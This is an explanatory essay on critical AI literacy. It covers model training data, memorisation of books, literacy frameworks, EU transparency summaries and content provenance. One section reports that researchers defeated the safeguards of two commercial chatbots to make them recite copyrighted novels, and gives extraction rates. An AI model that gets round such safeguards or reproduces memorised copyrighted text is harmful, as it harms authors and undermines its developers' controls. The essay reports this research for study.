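# Critical AI literacy: training data, provenance, authorship and the ethics of using generative tools

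## How generative tools are made from human work

Critical AI literacy is the ability to question how companies and researchers build an AI system, whose work they use, whose interests the system serves and whether to use it. Much of the debate concerns generative tools, which use a model to produce text, images, music or code. Such a model is a very large collection of numbers that developers calculate by running many existing works, called the training data, through a computer. Novelists, photographers, programmers and people posting on forums made most of these works, usually with no thought of AI.

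To judge whether generative tools use human work fairly, people need to know what happens to the works. In copyright suits, authors have called language models giant copy machines, while the companies reply that a model holds only statistical correlations and copies no particular work. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books and found that neither description fits.

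### Collecting and cleaning

Commercial developers publish little about their data. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, criticised the makers of the most popular systems for not disclosing even basic facts about it. Much more is public about Olmo 3, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the datasets and intermediate versions along with the finished model. Olmo 3 is smaller than the leading commercial models and its makers were more scrupulous than most, so it is a better guide to how language models are made than to how the industry behaves.

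The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of the web by Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives public pages. Filters removed spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact and near-exact duplicates left 9.7 billion, under 4 per cent of the original total.

Software then sorted the surviving pages by topic and scored them for quality. The team had trained the scoring program on examples of good text that included question-and-answer collections and people's conversations with chatbots, so pages that resembled those scored well. Without any input from the people who wrote the pages, the team dropped the low-scoring ones and repeated the best up to seven times in the final mix.

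The resulting mix held 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). Ordinary web pages made up 76.1 per cent, academic PDFs 13.6 per cent and computer code from the sharing site GitHub 6.9 per cent. Most of the remainder was mathematics. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together made up 0.04 per cent. The team collected the PDFs with its own crawler, which followed site owners' posted instructions for crawlers and did not bypass paywalls.

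Other developers have relied more heavily on books. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) cites a Google model from 2022 whose training data included 4 million books, about a fifth of the total by size. Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated through file-sharing. Anthropic bought printed books and destroyed them while scanning them, as Loakman and Lin (2026) recount in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*. Some companies also pay for news archives and stock-photo libraries, but Loakman and Lin judge that most large-scale training still relies on mass collection with little regard for licences.

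Image models need pictures with descriptions attached. The makers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, told the Copyright Office that they had trained it on a filtered subset of two billion image-caption pairs, too many for people to check one by one. LAION-5B, for a time among the most popular datasets of this kind, came down from its main hosting site after reports that it contained thousands of images of child sexual abuse. Image models can also be trained on smaller collections. Researchers at Cornell trained one on about 70 million pictures whose owners had released them under Creative Commons licences, and claimed results comparable to Stable Diffusion 2 with less than 3 per cent as much data.

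### Adjusting the numbers

The numbers inside a model are its parameters, and the Copyright Office explains them with a toy example. Suppose a firm wants to predict sales from advertising. It might begin with a guess:

Sales = 2 × Advertising + 5,000

The 2 and the 5,000 are parameters. The firm compares the formula's predictions with past sales, adjusts the two numbers to reduce the error, and repeats, perhaps ending at 50 and 7,500. A language model is trained on the same principle, except that it has billions of parameters, they start out random, and it predicts the next token of a text.

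The Office uses the example of a speech from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Given "There are few", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program checks what Austen wrote and shifts the parameters very slightly so that "people" becomes more likely in that position. It then does the same for each following token until the end of the passage. When another book has a sentence beginning "There are few sights", the parameters shift again. After trillions of these steps, the parameters no longer track any single sentence very closely. They reflect which tokens tend to follow others, and this includes grammar, a good deal of factual knowledge and the habits of particular genres.

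Many image models learn from a different prediction task. The training program adds random speckle to a captioned picture and adjusts the model's parameters so that it gets better at estimating which speckle was added. Subtracting the estimate recovers the picture. Once the model can do this well, a user can give it only speckle and a caption, and repeated subtraction produces a new picture.

After this stage, a language model can continue a text but is poor at answering questions, so developers train it further. For Olmo 3, they first added 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question-answering. Much of this text was generated by other models, in some cases by turning Reddit posts into quiz cards, so human work can also enter the training data indirectly.

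The next stage of training used example conversations showing what a good reply looks like, followed by pairs of replies with one marked as better. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million examples and 150,000 pairs. Of the examples, 302,406 came from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot. Developers often ask people to mark the better reply, which is the "human feedback" in accounts of chatbot training, though software now does part of the marking. A last round rewards replies that a program can confirm are correct, such as the answer to a sum.

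The later stages use much less material than the first. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates that the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 was trained on 23.7 terabytes of text in the first stage and 180 gigabytes in the conversational one. But the later material has a large effect on how the tool behaves, and it is where users' own words are most likely to end up. Loakman and Lin point out that people often agree to this use of their words in terms of service they have not understood.

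### Why a model is not a database

It is natural to picture a chatbot searching a store of documents, but the model contains no such store. To produce a sentence, the computer runs the prompt through the parameters, gets a list of probabilities, picks a token, and goes round again. (Some products attach a web search to the model. There a lookup does take place, but the search engine performs it.)

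A language model also lacks the room to store all its training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a model could predict only what it had retained. Capacity levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. If we extrapolate that figure to larger models, 7 billion parameters can retain around 3 gigabytes. Olmo 3's first-stage text is more than 7,000 times that size, and text cannot be compressed nearly that much. When trained on real text, the models retained specifics until their capacity filled, and then general patterns began to replace the specifics.

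A model without room for all its training data can still have room for *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Retaining a training work closely enough to reproduce passages or images from it is called memorisation. If a model produces a long, distinctive passage without using search, that passage must be encoded in its parameters, because it has no other source.

To tell memorisation from good guessing, researchers mostly rely on the length of the passage a model reproduces. Even a model that gave every correct next token a 90 per cent chance, which is very high, would have only about a half of one per cent chance (0.9^50) of getting fifty in a row. For ordinary unfamiliar prose, the probability is far lower. In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues ran Llama models on a novel published after the models' training. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no fifty-token passage reached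 a probability of even 10^-13 per cent. They counted a passage as memorised only at 0.1 per cent or above.

A model can complete a short passage word for word without having memorised it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier Olmo model on ten-token snippets of Wikipedia. It completed 7.54 per cent of the snippets from its training data word for word. It completed comparable snippets from outside the training data about a quarter as often, so roughly 24 per cent of the apparent hits were just predictable English.

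Morris and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a model can be coaxed into printing almost any string, so printing proves nothing about memorisation. The 2026 paper concedes the point for some methods. One technique got a Llama model to produce both a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. Comparing training texts with matched texts the model cannot have memorised answers the objection. If the model reproduces its training texts far more readily, predictability does not explain the gap. The comparison also shows that printed output understates what a model retains. Llama 3.1 70B held detectable traces of book passages that were too improbable for anyone ever to get the model to print them.

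### How much of a book comes out

The 2025 study covered models whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the models reproduced very little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, had memorised about 0.6 per cent of passages sampled at random from Books3. Companies cite averages like this when they call memorisation a rare bug.

Individual books varied widely around that average. The same model had memorised effectively all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and about 96 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel, and it generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of the Harry Potter novel from its opening words. It had memorised about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist* but below 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey. A similarly sized model from Alibaba had memorised under 6 per cent of *The Alchemist*.

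Researchers only partly understand why models memorise some works and not others. Larger models memorise more, and models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. Microsoft did not train one of its models on whole copyrighted books, but the model could still complete Bible verses and lines from a Barack Obama speech when a book quoted them, presumably because the web contains many copies of both.

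Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried thirteen books on four of them in August and September 2025. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Longest near-exact passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
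| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words |

The researchers had to defeat the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1 to get these results, while Gemini and Grok continued the text without that step. Settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking, and the companies have since replaced all four models with newer ones. Most of the other runs on books in copyright yielded 10 per cent or less. Even a small percentage can be a lot of text, as GPT-4.1's 4 per cent came to about 3,200 words. A novel that went on sale in July 2025, too late for any of the four models to have trained on it, yielded nothing.

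When asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 also wrote a scene with George R. R. Martin's characters and much the same events in different sentences. Ahmed and colleagues scored this as zero reproduction. That is correct as a measure of copied wording, but it does not capture the reuse of characters and events, which Martin might still object to.

### Four questions

Arguments about generative tools often go wrong because people treat four questions as one. Courts have begun to consider some of them separately.

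- **What went in?** This is a question of fact about the training data, and often only the developer can answer it.
- **On what terms?** A work may be out of copyright, openly licensed, bought, scraped from a public page or pirated.
- **What came out?** A given output may repeat a work word for word, borrow its characters and plot, or resemble nothing in particular.
- **Who made the output?** The candidates include the person who wrote the prompt, the developer and the creators of the training data, and perhaps the right answer is sometimes nobody.

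Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Meta trained Llama on a pirated copy of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, and Kadrey sued, but almost none of the book can be extracted from the model. Someone who used Llama to draft a detective story would almost certainly not be copying Kadrey, though Kadrey could still object to how Meta got the book. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, by contrast, has long been out of copyright, so training on it needs no one's permission, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94 per cent of it. A student who handed in a chapter of that output as their own work would not infringe copyright but would be lying about who wrote it.

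## Functional and critical AI literacy

Functional AI literacy is the ability to operate AI tools, check their outputs and describe roughly how they work. Critical AI literacy means also asking how a system was made, whose interests it serves and whether to use it. For example, a student with functional literacy who asked a chatbot for a gothic chapter would know that it might reproduce one of Mary Shelley's, and would check. With critical literacy, the student would also ask what else the developer had trained the chatbot on, whether anyone had agreed to that, and whether a chatbot should be writing the chapter.

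Writers on education often don't distinguish between functional and critical AI literacy. Gu and Ericson (2025), in *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education*, reviewed 124 studies and found that researchers used "AI literacy" to describe both kindergarten children playing with social robots and computer-science undergraduates practising their prompts. The term alone therefore gives parents little idea of what a school teaches.

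### Where "critical" comes from

The division between functional and critical literacy is older than AI. Gu and Ericson trace it to research on reading and writing, where Sylvia Scribner in 1984 described three views of literacy: as the skill needed for everyday tasks, as a source of power for communities trying to improve their position, and as a mark of personal virtue. Stuart Selber later divided digital literacy similarly into functional, critical and rhetorical kinds, where "rhetorical" meant the ability to make one's own digital work.

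The strong sense of "critical" comes from Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator who taught adults to read. In *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* (1970), he compared ordinary schooling to banking, with the teacher depositing information and the students storing it. Freire thought that people taught this way learn to fit into the world as it is. He wanted teachers and students to examine the students' circumstances together, as things that people had made and could change. On this view, a farm labourer who can read a tenancy contract aloud is only partly literate until he can also ask why the landowner gets to write it.

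Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, trace the idea through two later fields. In media education, Len Masterman argued in *Teaching the Media* that knowing how to read and produce media was not enough. A critical reader of a newspaper can follow a report and spot an error in it, but also asks who owns the paper and which stories it leaves out. Similarly, librarians had taught students to check a source's author and date, and by 2015, when Eamon Tewell reviewed a decade of "critical information literacy", many were also teaching them to ask how catalogues and databases give some sources more authority than others.

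Freire's approach needs some adjustment to fit AI. His students were poor, and they learned to name injustices that other people did to them. A student using a chatbot may instead be among those who benefit, getting cheap help from a system that a company built from strangers' writing. The student may also have written some of that material, on a forum or in an earlier conversation with a chatbot. When students ask "Whose interests does it serve?", the answer may therefore include their own, so a teacher can't expect them to discover only that they are victims.

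### Definitions since 2020

In 2020, Duri Long and Brian Magerko wrote the definition of AI literacy that researchers cite most. They described it as a set of seventeen competencies that let people evaluate AI technologies critically, communicate and collaborate with AI, and use it as a tool at home, online and at work. Much of this is functional. Even the critical evaluation could be limited to testing whether a face-recognition system works equally well on everyone, without asking where the photographs came from. Hossain, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* that frameworks of that period dealt mainly with systems that classify things, which were easier to understand than a chatbot because their range of outputs was limited.

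Gu and Ericson sort studies by the purpose of the teaching, which reveals more than sorting by topic. A lesson on bias in hiring software is critical if it aims to prepare citizens to take part in debates about regulation, but functional if it aims to make employees better at working with AI. One taxonomy in the review justified its social and ethical content by its benefit to employees' work with AI. Of the 124 studies, 88 had a functional purpose. Studies that treated AI as a tool multiplied from 2023, after ChatGPT's release, but relatively few had a critical purpose. The review's search stopped in July 2024, so the balance may have shifted since.

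Later definitions vary in how broadly they use the word "critical". *Critical artificial intelligence literacy* (Veldhuis et al., 2025), as summarised by Lee and Yu in *What Does It Mean to Use AI Critically?* (2026), names three activities: analysing how AI enters everyday life and shapes identity, evaluating how people apply it, and imagining responsible ways to use it. This summary is mostly about AI in use, with little or no attention to how companies obtain the material to build it.

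Lee and Yu's own study uses an even narrower sense of the term. They built a chatbot to help 44 students at two American universities, most of them master's students in instructional technology, with a course project. When the chatbot made a suggestion, the student had to choose "accept" or "adapt" and write down why. From these reasons, Lee and Yu drew eight criteria: accuracy, completeness, relevance to the task, fit with the audience, practicality, creativity, fairness, and whether acting on the suggestion would be responsible. These criteria are useful for judging a chatbot's answers, but none of them concerns whose work the model was trained on, so a student could apply all eight to a chatbot trained entirely on stolen books and find nothing wrong.

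*Critical* is often used like this even by writers who invoke Freire. *Beyond technical skills* (2025), an article by geographers at the University of British Columbia, proposes teaching students to recognise how AI may reinforce existing power structures. But the three gaps it identifies in students' skills are more modest: choosing suitable tools, questioning what the tools produce, and combining generated text with academic sources. The class discusses ethics and bias only after students have used tools that the instructor picked.

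Lund and Teel, information scientists at the University of North Texas, go furthest in the other direction. They start from Michel Foucault's idea of power-knowledge. Foucault argued that fields such as psychiatry and criminology produced knowledge about people and new ways of classifying and governing them at the same time, so the knowledge and the power can't be understood separately. Lund and Teel think a chatbot's answer works similarly, because it reflects the authority of the institutions and cultures that wrote most of the training text.

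They therefore divide users into consumers and agents. A consumer judges AI outputs by established standards and acts on them, perhaps very competently. An agent also understands how the system came to produce those outputs, can challenge the assumptions behind them, and can take some part in governing the system. Their version of AI literacy has three corresponding parts: using AI for one's own purposes, questioning how it produces what it presents as knowledge, and taking part in its governance. Their examples of the last include the public consultation on the EU's AI Act and a Detroit coalition's work on community control of data.

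Some of Lund and Teel's claims about training data are weaker than the theory. They write that scientific consensus enters a model's answers through the "statistical dominance of peer-reviewed text". But ordinary web pages far outweighed academic PDFs in Olmo 3's training mix, and journal articles seem unlikely to dominate the mix of a developer that relied more on books. Their claim about the dominance of English is better supported, since Olmo 3's makers kept only English text.

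They also recommend an exercise called counter-prompting, in which the user asks a chatbot for the dominant view on a disputed question, then for a dissenting view, and then for the perspectives missing from its training data. Asking for dissent can be useful. But the model has no list of its training documents to consult, so its answer about the gaps is a prediction of plausible text, like the rest of its output. Although the exercise is meant to teach critical literacy, a student who treated that answer as a report on the dataset would be making a mistake in functional literacy.

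### Three test cases

Consider someone who gets excellent work out of a chatbot and believes that it searches a database of documents. This skilled prompter meets most of Long and Magerko's definition, and she could apply all eight of Lee and Yu's criteria. She still has a gap in functional literacy, since she can operate the tool but cannot describe it. If she asks for references, an invented title will look to her like a document that the system found. Her mistake also distorts her idea of what would be fair. She may suppose that a novelist who objects can have her book taken out, as a library withdraws a copy, when deleting the file would leave the model's parameters exactly as they were. (With a web search attached, she is partly right.)

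The engineer has the opposite problem. He can explain filtering, deduplication and parameter updates, but he has never asked whose work went through them. Teachers often hope that technical knowledge will prevent this. Gu and Ericson's review includes twelve courses that brought machine learning into schools. Six of them taught almost nothing else, with a stated aim of making learners critical or empowered. The engineer took the advanced version of that course, and it did not have that effect. In Lund and Teel's terms he is a sophisticated consumer, because he uses his skills only to treat AI as a productivity tool.

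That verdict may be too quick, because literacy is an ability, and people can have abilities they don't use. Someone who can read but never opens a book is still literate. We could test the engineer by asking him where the documents came from, on what terms, and who gained from their use. If he can work out a good answer, he had the ability and lacked only the habit. If he says this is a matter for the legal department, he probably lacked both. Lund and Teel avoid the difficulty by calling literacy a practice, so a person who never questions the system does not have it. The 2026 framework from the European Union and the OECD gets a similar result by pairing every competence with attitudes such as "curious" and "responsible".

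An illustrator refuses to use image generators because, she says, they keep copies of her drawings and paste pieces of them together. She has asked the questions that make up critical literacy: whose work the system uses, who benefits and whether to use it. Lund and Teel state that a person with modest technical skills can exercise agency. But her description of how the generators work is wrong. Although image models memorise some pictures, they make new ones from random noise rather than from a stock of old ones.

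How much the error matters depends on why she objects. If she thinks the machine pastes in pieces of her drawings, a correct explanation removes most of her objection, but it makes no difference if she objects because the company took her drawings without asking. She may not know which reason is hers until somebody explains the process. Critical literacy therefore requires enough functional literacy to tell which facts the argument depends on, but not the ability to write a good prompt.

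### What the official frameworks leave out

Lund and Teel use their definition to criticise four official frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. They find "no substantive treatment of training data politics" or of participation in governance in any of the four. They conclude that the frameworks teach people to use AI carefully without addressing the AI systems themselves.

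For the EU-OECD framework, Lund and Teel cite Milberg's (2025) *Why AI literacy is now a core competency in education*, a World Economic Forum web article that describes the May 2025 review draft. They cite neither the draft itself nor the final text, which came out on 18 June 2026, shortly before their paper in July. They also quote the framework as calling for learners to become AI's "ethical stewards", but the phrase is Milberg's own, from the article's closing appeal for readers' comments.

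Even the draft was less open to criticism than its critics suggest. The OECD and European Commission's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2025) listed the ethics of how developers collect and classify training data among the things learners should consider. It also said AI literacy prepares people to ask what AI should do and "whom it serves". Both remarks, however, appeared in the document's rationale, which is not classroom guidance.

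The final version, the OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), has 19 competences in four domains. Engage with AI has seven, which include recognising AI, checking its outputs, and understanding bias and energy use. Create with AI, Manage AI and Shape AI have four each, covering respectively making things with AI, deciding which tasks to give it, and examining and improving how people design it. The draft called the last domain "designing AI" and had 22 competences by the count of the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, or 23 by Milberg's. Each competence now comes with expectations at three levels, classroom scenarios, and a list of the knowledge, skills and attitudes it requires. According to Rowe's (2026) announcement of the final text, more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft. The framework is likely to influence what schools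 test, because it accompanies an assessment of media and AI literacy planned for 2029 in PISA, the OECD's international comparison of 15-year-olds.

The final text of the AILit Framework addresses training data. One knowledge statement in the online version is that datasets may include copyright-protected material and data obtained unethically or without consent. Another is that AI systems reflect labour practices and "unequal global conditions". At the advanced level, learners analyse how companies and institutions may build AI to serve particular interests, and one competence deals with authenticity and intellectual property.

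Whether it is *substantive* is more arguable. Statements like these appear in the reference material, and a teacher can easily teach the scenarios without them. In the scenario for choosing training data, learners plan what they could collect from the internet to train a recycling sorter, but the discussion covers accuracy and not whether they may collect the data. Lund and Teel have a better case on governance. Learners research policies on data centres, and in Shape AI they design and improve systems in class, but none of the 19 competences is about taking part in regulation, public consultation or collective bargaining. So the charge fails for training data, at least in its strong form, and mostly holds for governance.

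Lund and Teel's explanation of the gap is less convincing. They say the omission reflects the interests of the institutions that write AI literacy curricula, which are "typically the same institutions that create AI systems". But none of their four examples comes from an AI company. They also note that Penn State's framework explicitly addresses equity, labour and democracy, which weakens their claim that all four share the same omission.

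Uneven coverage probably has more mundane causes as well. Hossain and colleagues coded 67 publications on AI literacy in education and found that most of the attention went to knowledge and skills, while only a minority discussed equity and agency substantively. A school can test whether a pupil has spotted a false date far more easily than whether the pupil has thought well about power.

### Does the definition contain its own conclusion?

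A student in a critical AI literacy course might examine the training data, the licences and the companies' finances, and conclude that the companies have behaved acceptably. If she fails for that conclusion, the course is teaching a political position, and "literacy" is the wrong name for it. People can read a newspaper whether or not they agree with it, and critical AI literacy should likewise be open to people with different opinions.

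Lund and Teel are open to this objection. They say that AI literacy should equip people to "resist" the assumptions that structure AI systems, which presumes that those assumptions deserve resistance. They conclude that discussion of AI literacy which avoids politics is "not neutral but complicit". On this view, a teacher who decides that ten lessons are best spent on checking outputs is complicit, rather than just making a debatable choice about the timetable. Some of this problem comes from Freire, who wanted education to help people transform the world. His approach does not easily accommodate a student who examines the world and approves of most of it.

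One reply is that functional courses have conclusions built into them too. In the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*, AI literacy is what people need "to thrive in a world influenced by AI", so learners start from the assumption that such a world is coming and that they should do well in it. The British Columbia geographers begin their teaching cycle by having the instructor explain why generative AI is relevant to the task. The AILit Framework lists AI's lack of originality as knowledge, yet elsewhere suggests that learners compare human and generated poems and discuss what makes something original. These examples show that the fault is common, but not that it is harmless in critical courses.

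A better reply is that critical questions leave their answers open. "Whose interests does it serve?" assumes only that the system serves somebody's interests, which is true of any product. "Should I use it?" can be answered yes. In the framework Hossain and colleagues propose for teachers, adopting a tool, restricting it and refusing it can each be an exercise of agency if the teacher has reasons. Rowe says that refusal "can be" a responsible and informed choice, which implies that some refusals may be neither. Lund and Teel themselves grant that AI has given people with modest means access to legal, medical and financial knowledge that they once had to pay professionals for.

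There is also a little evidence for looking at people's reasons for using or refusing a tool instead of the decision itself. Lee and Yu compared students who accepted the chatbot's suggestions with students who adapted them. On a measure of how well they evaluated information, the adapters averaged 1.61 and the accepters 1.44, a gap that chance could easily produce. Several accepters gave sensible reasons for accepting. With 44 students, the study could have missed a modest difference, and it concerned suggestions about coursework, not the ethics of training. Even so, knowing that someone uses or refuses the tool likewise does not tell us how well that person has thought about it.

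The question can still be asked in a loaded way. A course that asks it of AI companies but never of the publishers and record labels in dispute with them has picked a side, because the publishers and labels have commercial interests too. The choice of facts matters as much. Teaching students that Meta trained Llama on pirated books is not indoctrination, even if they think worse of Meta as a result. But a course that taught this and never mentioned Olmo 3 or the Cornell image model, whose makers took more care, would give students a false idea of what is possible, even if everything it taught was true.

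A built-in conclusion would do the most damage in marking, where it is also easiest to detect. If two students study the same tool and reach opposite conclusions, a fair marking scheme must allow both to get full marks. Lund and Teel describe their proposal as a theoretical frame and leave assessment to later work, so nobody can yet say whether a student who approves of the companies would pass their course.

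## Provenance and attribution of training data and outputs

Art dealers use the word *provenance* for the history of a painting's owners. In discussions of AI, it covers two different records, one for training data and one for outputs. People often confuse both with attribution.

Suppose a café owner makes a poster with an image generator. Dataset provenance is the record of where the generator's training pictures came from, who made them and on what terms the developer obtained them. Content provenance is the record of how the owner made and edited the poster, including any use of AI. Training-data attribution means estimating which training pictures shaped the poster, and by how much. Even if the developer published every picture it trained on, the owner still wouldn't know which ones shaped the poster. A label could prove that the poster came from an AI tool without revealing anything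 about the training.

### Records of the training data

A photographer puts a picture on her website with her name and a licence beneath it. A crawler copies the page, someone extracts the picture's address and caption for an image dataset, and a developer combines that dataset with ten more. By then her name and licence are gone, even if everyone acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues describe the problem as most acute in collections that bundle hundreds of smaller datasets.

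The obvious remedy is for dataset makers to publish a page stating who collected the data, when, from where and under which licences. Many developers don't write even basic documentation. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of the sharing site Hugging Face in which only 44.2 per cent of models had a documentation page.

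The European Union has made a short version compulsory. Under its AI Act, any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) supplies the form, which calls for different levels of detail depending on the source:

| Kind of data | What the developer must publish |
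|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already public, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the developer crawled | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of content |
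| Users' data | Whether the developer used any, and from which of its services |
| AI-generated data | Which models generated it |

Small firms can list fewer domain names. For the amount of text, developers choose one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The middle band covers a ten-thousandfold range and the top one has no upper limit, so, as Maynard points out, GPT-5.5 and an open model with only three billion parameters fall in the same band. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for settling for these ranges after the group had proposed precise figures.

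The Commission also decided not to require a list of individual works, reasoning that the law requires only a "summary". It recommends, but does not require, that developers answer rightsholders who ask whether they scraped a particular site. A newspaper could therefore expect to find its domain name in a properly completed form, but a novelist could not expect to find her book there. An illustrator's small portfolio site might well fall outside the top tenth of domains.

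Even a newspaper may not learn much from a developer's published summary of its training data. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI ticks the top size band for text, images, audio and video, and names one public dataset, Common Crawl. Where the European Commission's form calls for domain names, OpenAI gives types of site, such as legal resources and "region-specific portals". The form has "yes" and "no" boxes for whether the developer has licensed data from rightsholders, but OpenAI added and ticked a box marked "Other". It also dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, so some of the pages presumably came from another organisation's crawl, which it does not identify.

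A careful reader can still find some useful facts in the summary. Site owners can learn that the crawler to block is called GPTBot. ChatGPT users can learn that OpenAI may train on their conversations, subject to privacy settings, but only if they read past the first box. There, OpenAI answers "no" to whether it trained on interactions with the model itself, perhaps because GPT-6 Astra was not yet on the market. It then answers "yes" for its other products and lists ChatGPT among them.

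Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin look for public summaries of AI training data and grade them. In January 2026 they found four, plus a Microsoft document that looked like one, and nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By 7 August, five days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, they had found 39, according to the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). None of the developers had listed the websites they crawled. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* later listed 80 summaries as found and 46 as apparently missing. The summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while the one for the Swiss public model Apertus got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness.

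These grades measure how well developers fill in the form. The lab treats optional fields as compulsory, so a C does not show that a company broke the law. A developer can also earn an A for data it collected without asking anyone's permission.

In late August the Commission asked more than 30 AI developers, including some that had published no summary, to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission will not check whether a developer used a given work.

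Better compliance might not help creators much. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare such rules to nutrition labels and argue that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on what makes disclosure effective. An illustrator who reads that a model's training data includes Common Crawl can look up whether Common Crawl ever copied her site. But developers seldom state which snapshots they used, and they discard most pages (Olmo 3's developers kept under 4 per cent), so finding her site there would show only that the developer could have used her pages.

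Under California's disclosure law, AB 2013, an illustrator who wonders what xAI's Grok was trained on may get the name of a source and a range of dates, but no searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). xAI has asked an appeals court to block the law.

Another California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the registered copyrighted works they train on. Joe Mullin argues on Techdirt that this is practically impossible because the U.S. Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of such works. Without one, developers can't sort billions of pages by copyright status, but that doesn't justify withholding the domain names, since a company that crawled the sites must have had their addresses.

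Creators can also try to test a model whose training data is undisclosed, usually by checking whether it predicts a text suspiciously well. This method can point to the wrong dataset. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 7,000 conversations between patients and doctors, paraphrased to hide their source. A lower score on the standard test is supposed to mean that the model trained on the text, but the real conversations scored 0.411 and comparable ones by ChatGPT scored 0.115. Machine-written text is simple, so models predict it well whether or not they have trained on it.

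The researchers' own method compares a model's general output with a whole dataset, and it still worked after paraphrasing. It could help a clinic with a large specialised collection, but it may not help a poet with one poem among billions of documents. The researchers warn that the same technique could help people extract private data.

When a model is fully open, people can check what it was trained on. The data that Ettinger and colleagues released for Olmo 3 includes the 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text from which they drew the main training mix, and anyone with enough storage can search it for a name or a sentence. But publishing the data also means redistributing other people's work. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) note in *OLMoTrace* that even a search tool for such data can make copyrighted text and personal information easier to find.

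### Labels and watermarks on outputs

Content provenance concerns how a particular file was made. Since 2 August 2026, EU rules have required clear labels and machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, video and audio (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Developers mainly use signed metadata and watermarks. OpenAI combines them and offers a public checking tool.

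Metadata is information that sits in a file alongside the picture, like the date in a phone photo. The leading standard for signing it is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. The public name for the result is Content Credentials. For the café poster, the process would go like this:

1. The image generator writes a list of statements about the file, called a manifest. It covers which software made the picture, when, and whether the software used generative AI.
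2. The software computes a hash of the picture, a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes even one pixel, and adds it to the manifest.
3. The company signs the manifest with a secret digital key. A certificate ties the key to the company.
4. Anyone with checking software can recompute the hash and test the signature. If both match, the company did sign those statements and nobody has altered the picture since.

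If the owner then crops the poster in an editor that supports the standard, the editor adds a second signed manifest that refers to the first.

A valid signature on a provenance record proves who made the statements in it, but they may still be false or misleading. Someone could point a camera that signs its photos at a screen showing an AI picture and get a valid record that presents the result as a genuine photograph. More often, the record is lost. It is stored beside the picture, so a screenshot doesn't capture it. Many websites and apps also strip metadata when they process an upload, and someone who wants to remove the record can do so in seconds.

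A watermark is part of the content. For images, developers can train two programs together. One makes changes across the whole picture that are too small to see, and the other learns to detect them, even after cropping or compression. The mark usually remains in a screenshot, but heavy editing or redrawing the picture with another image generator can destroy it.

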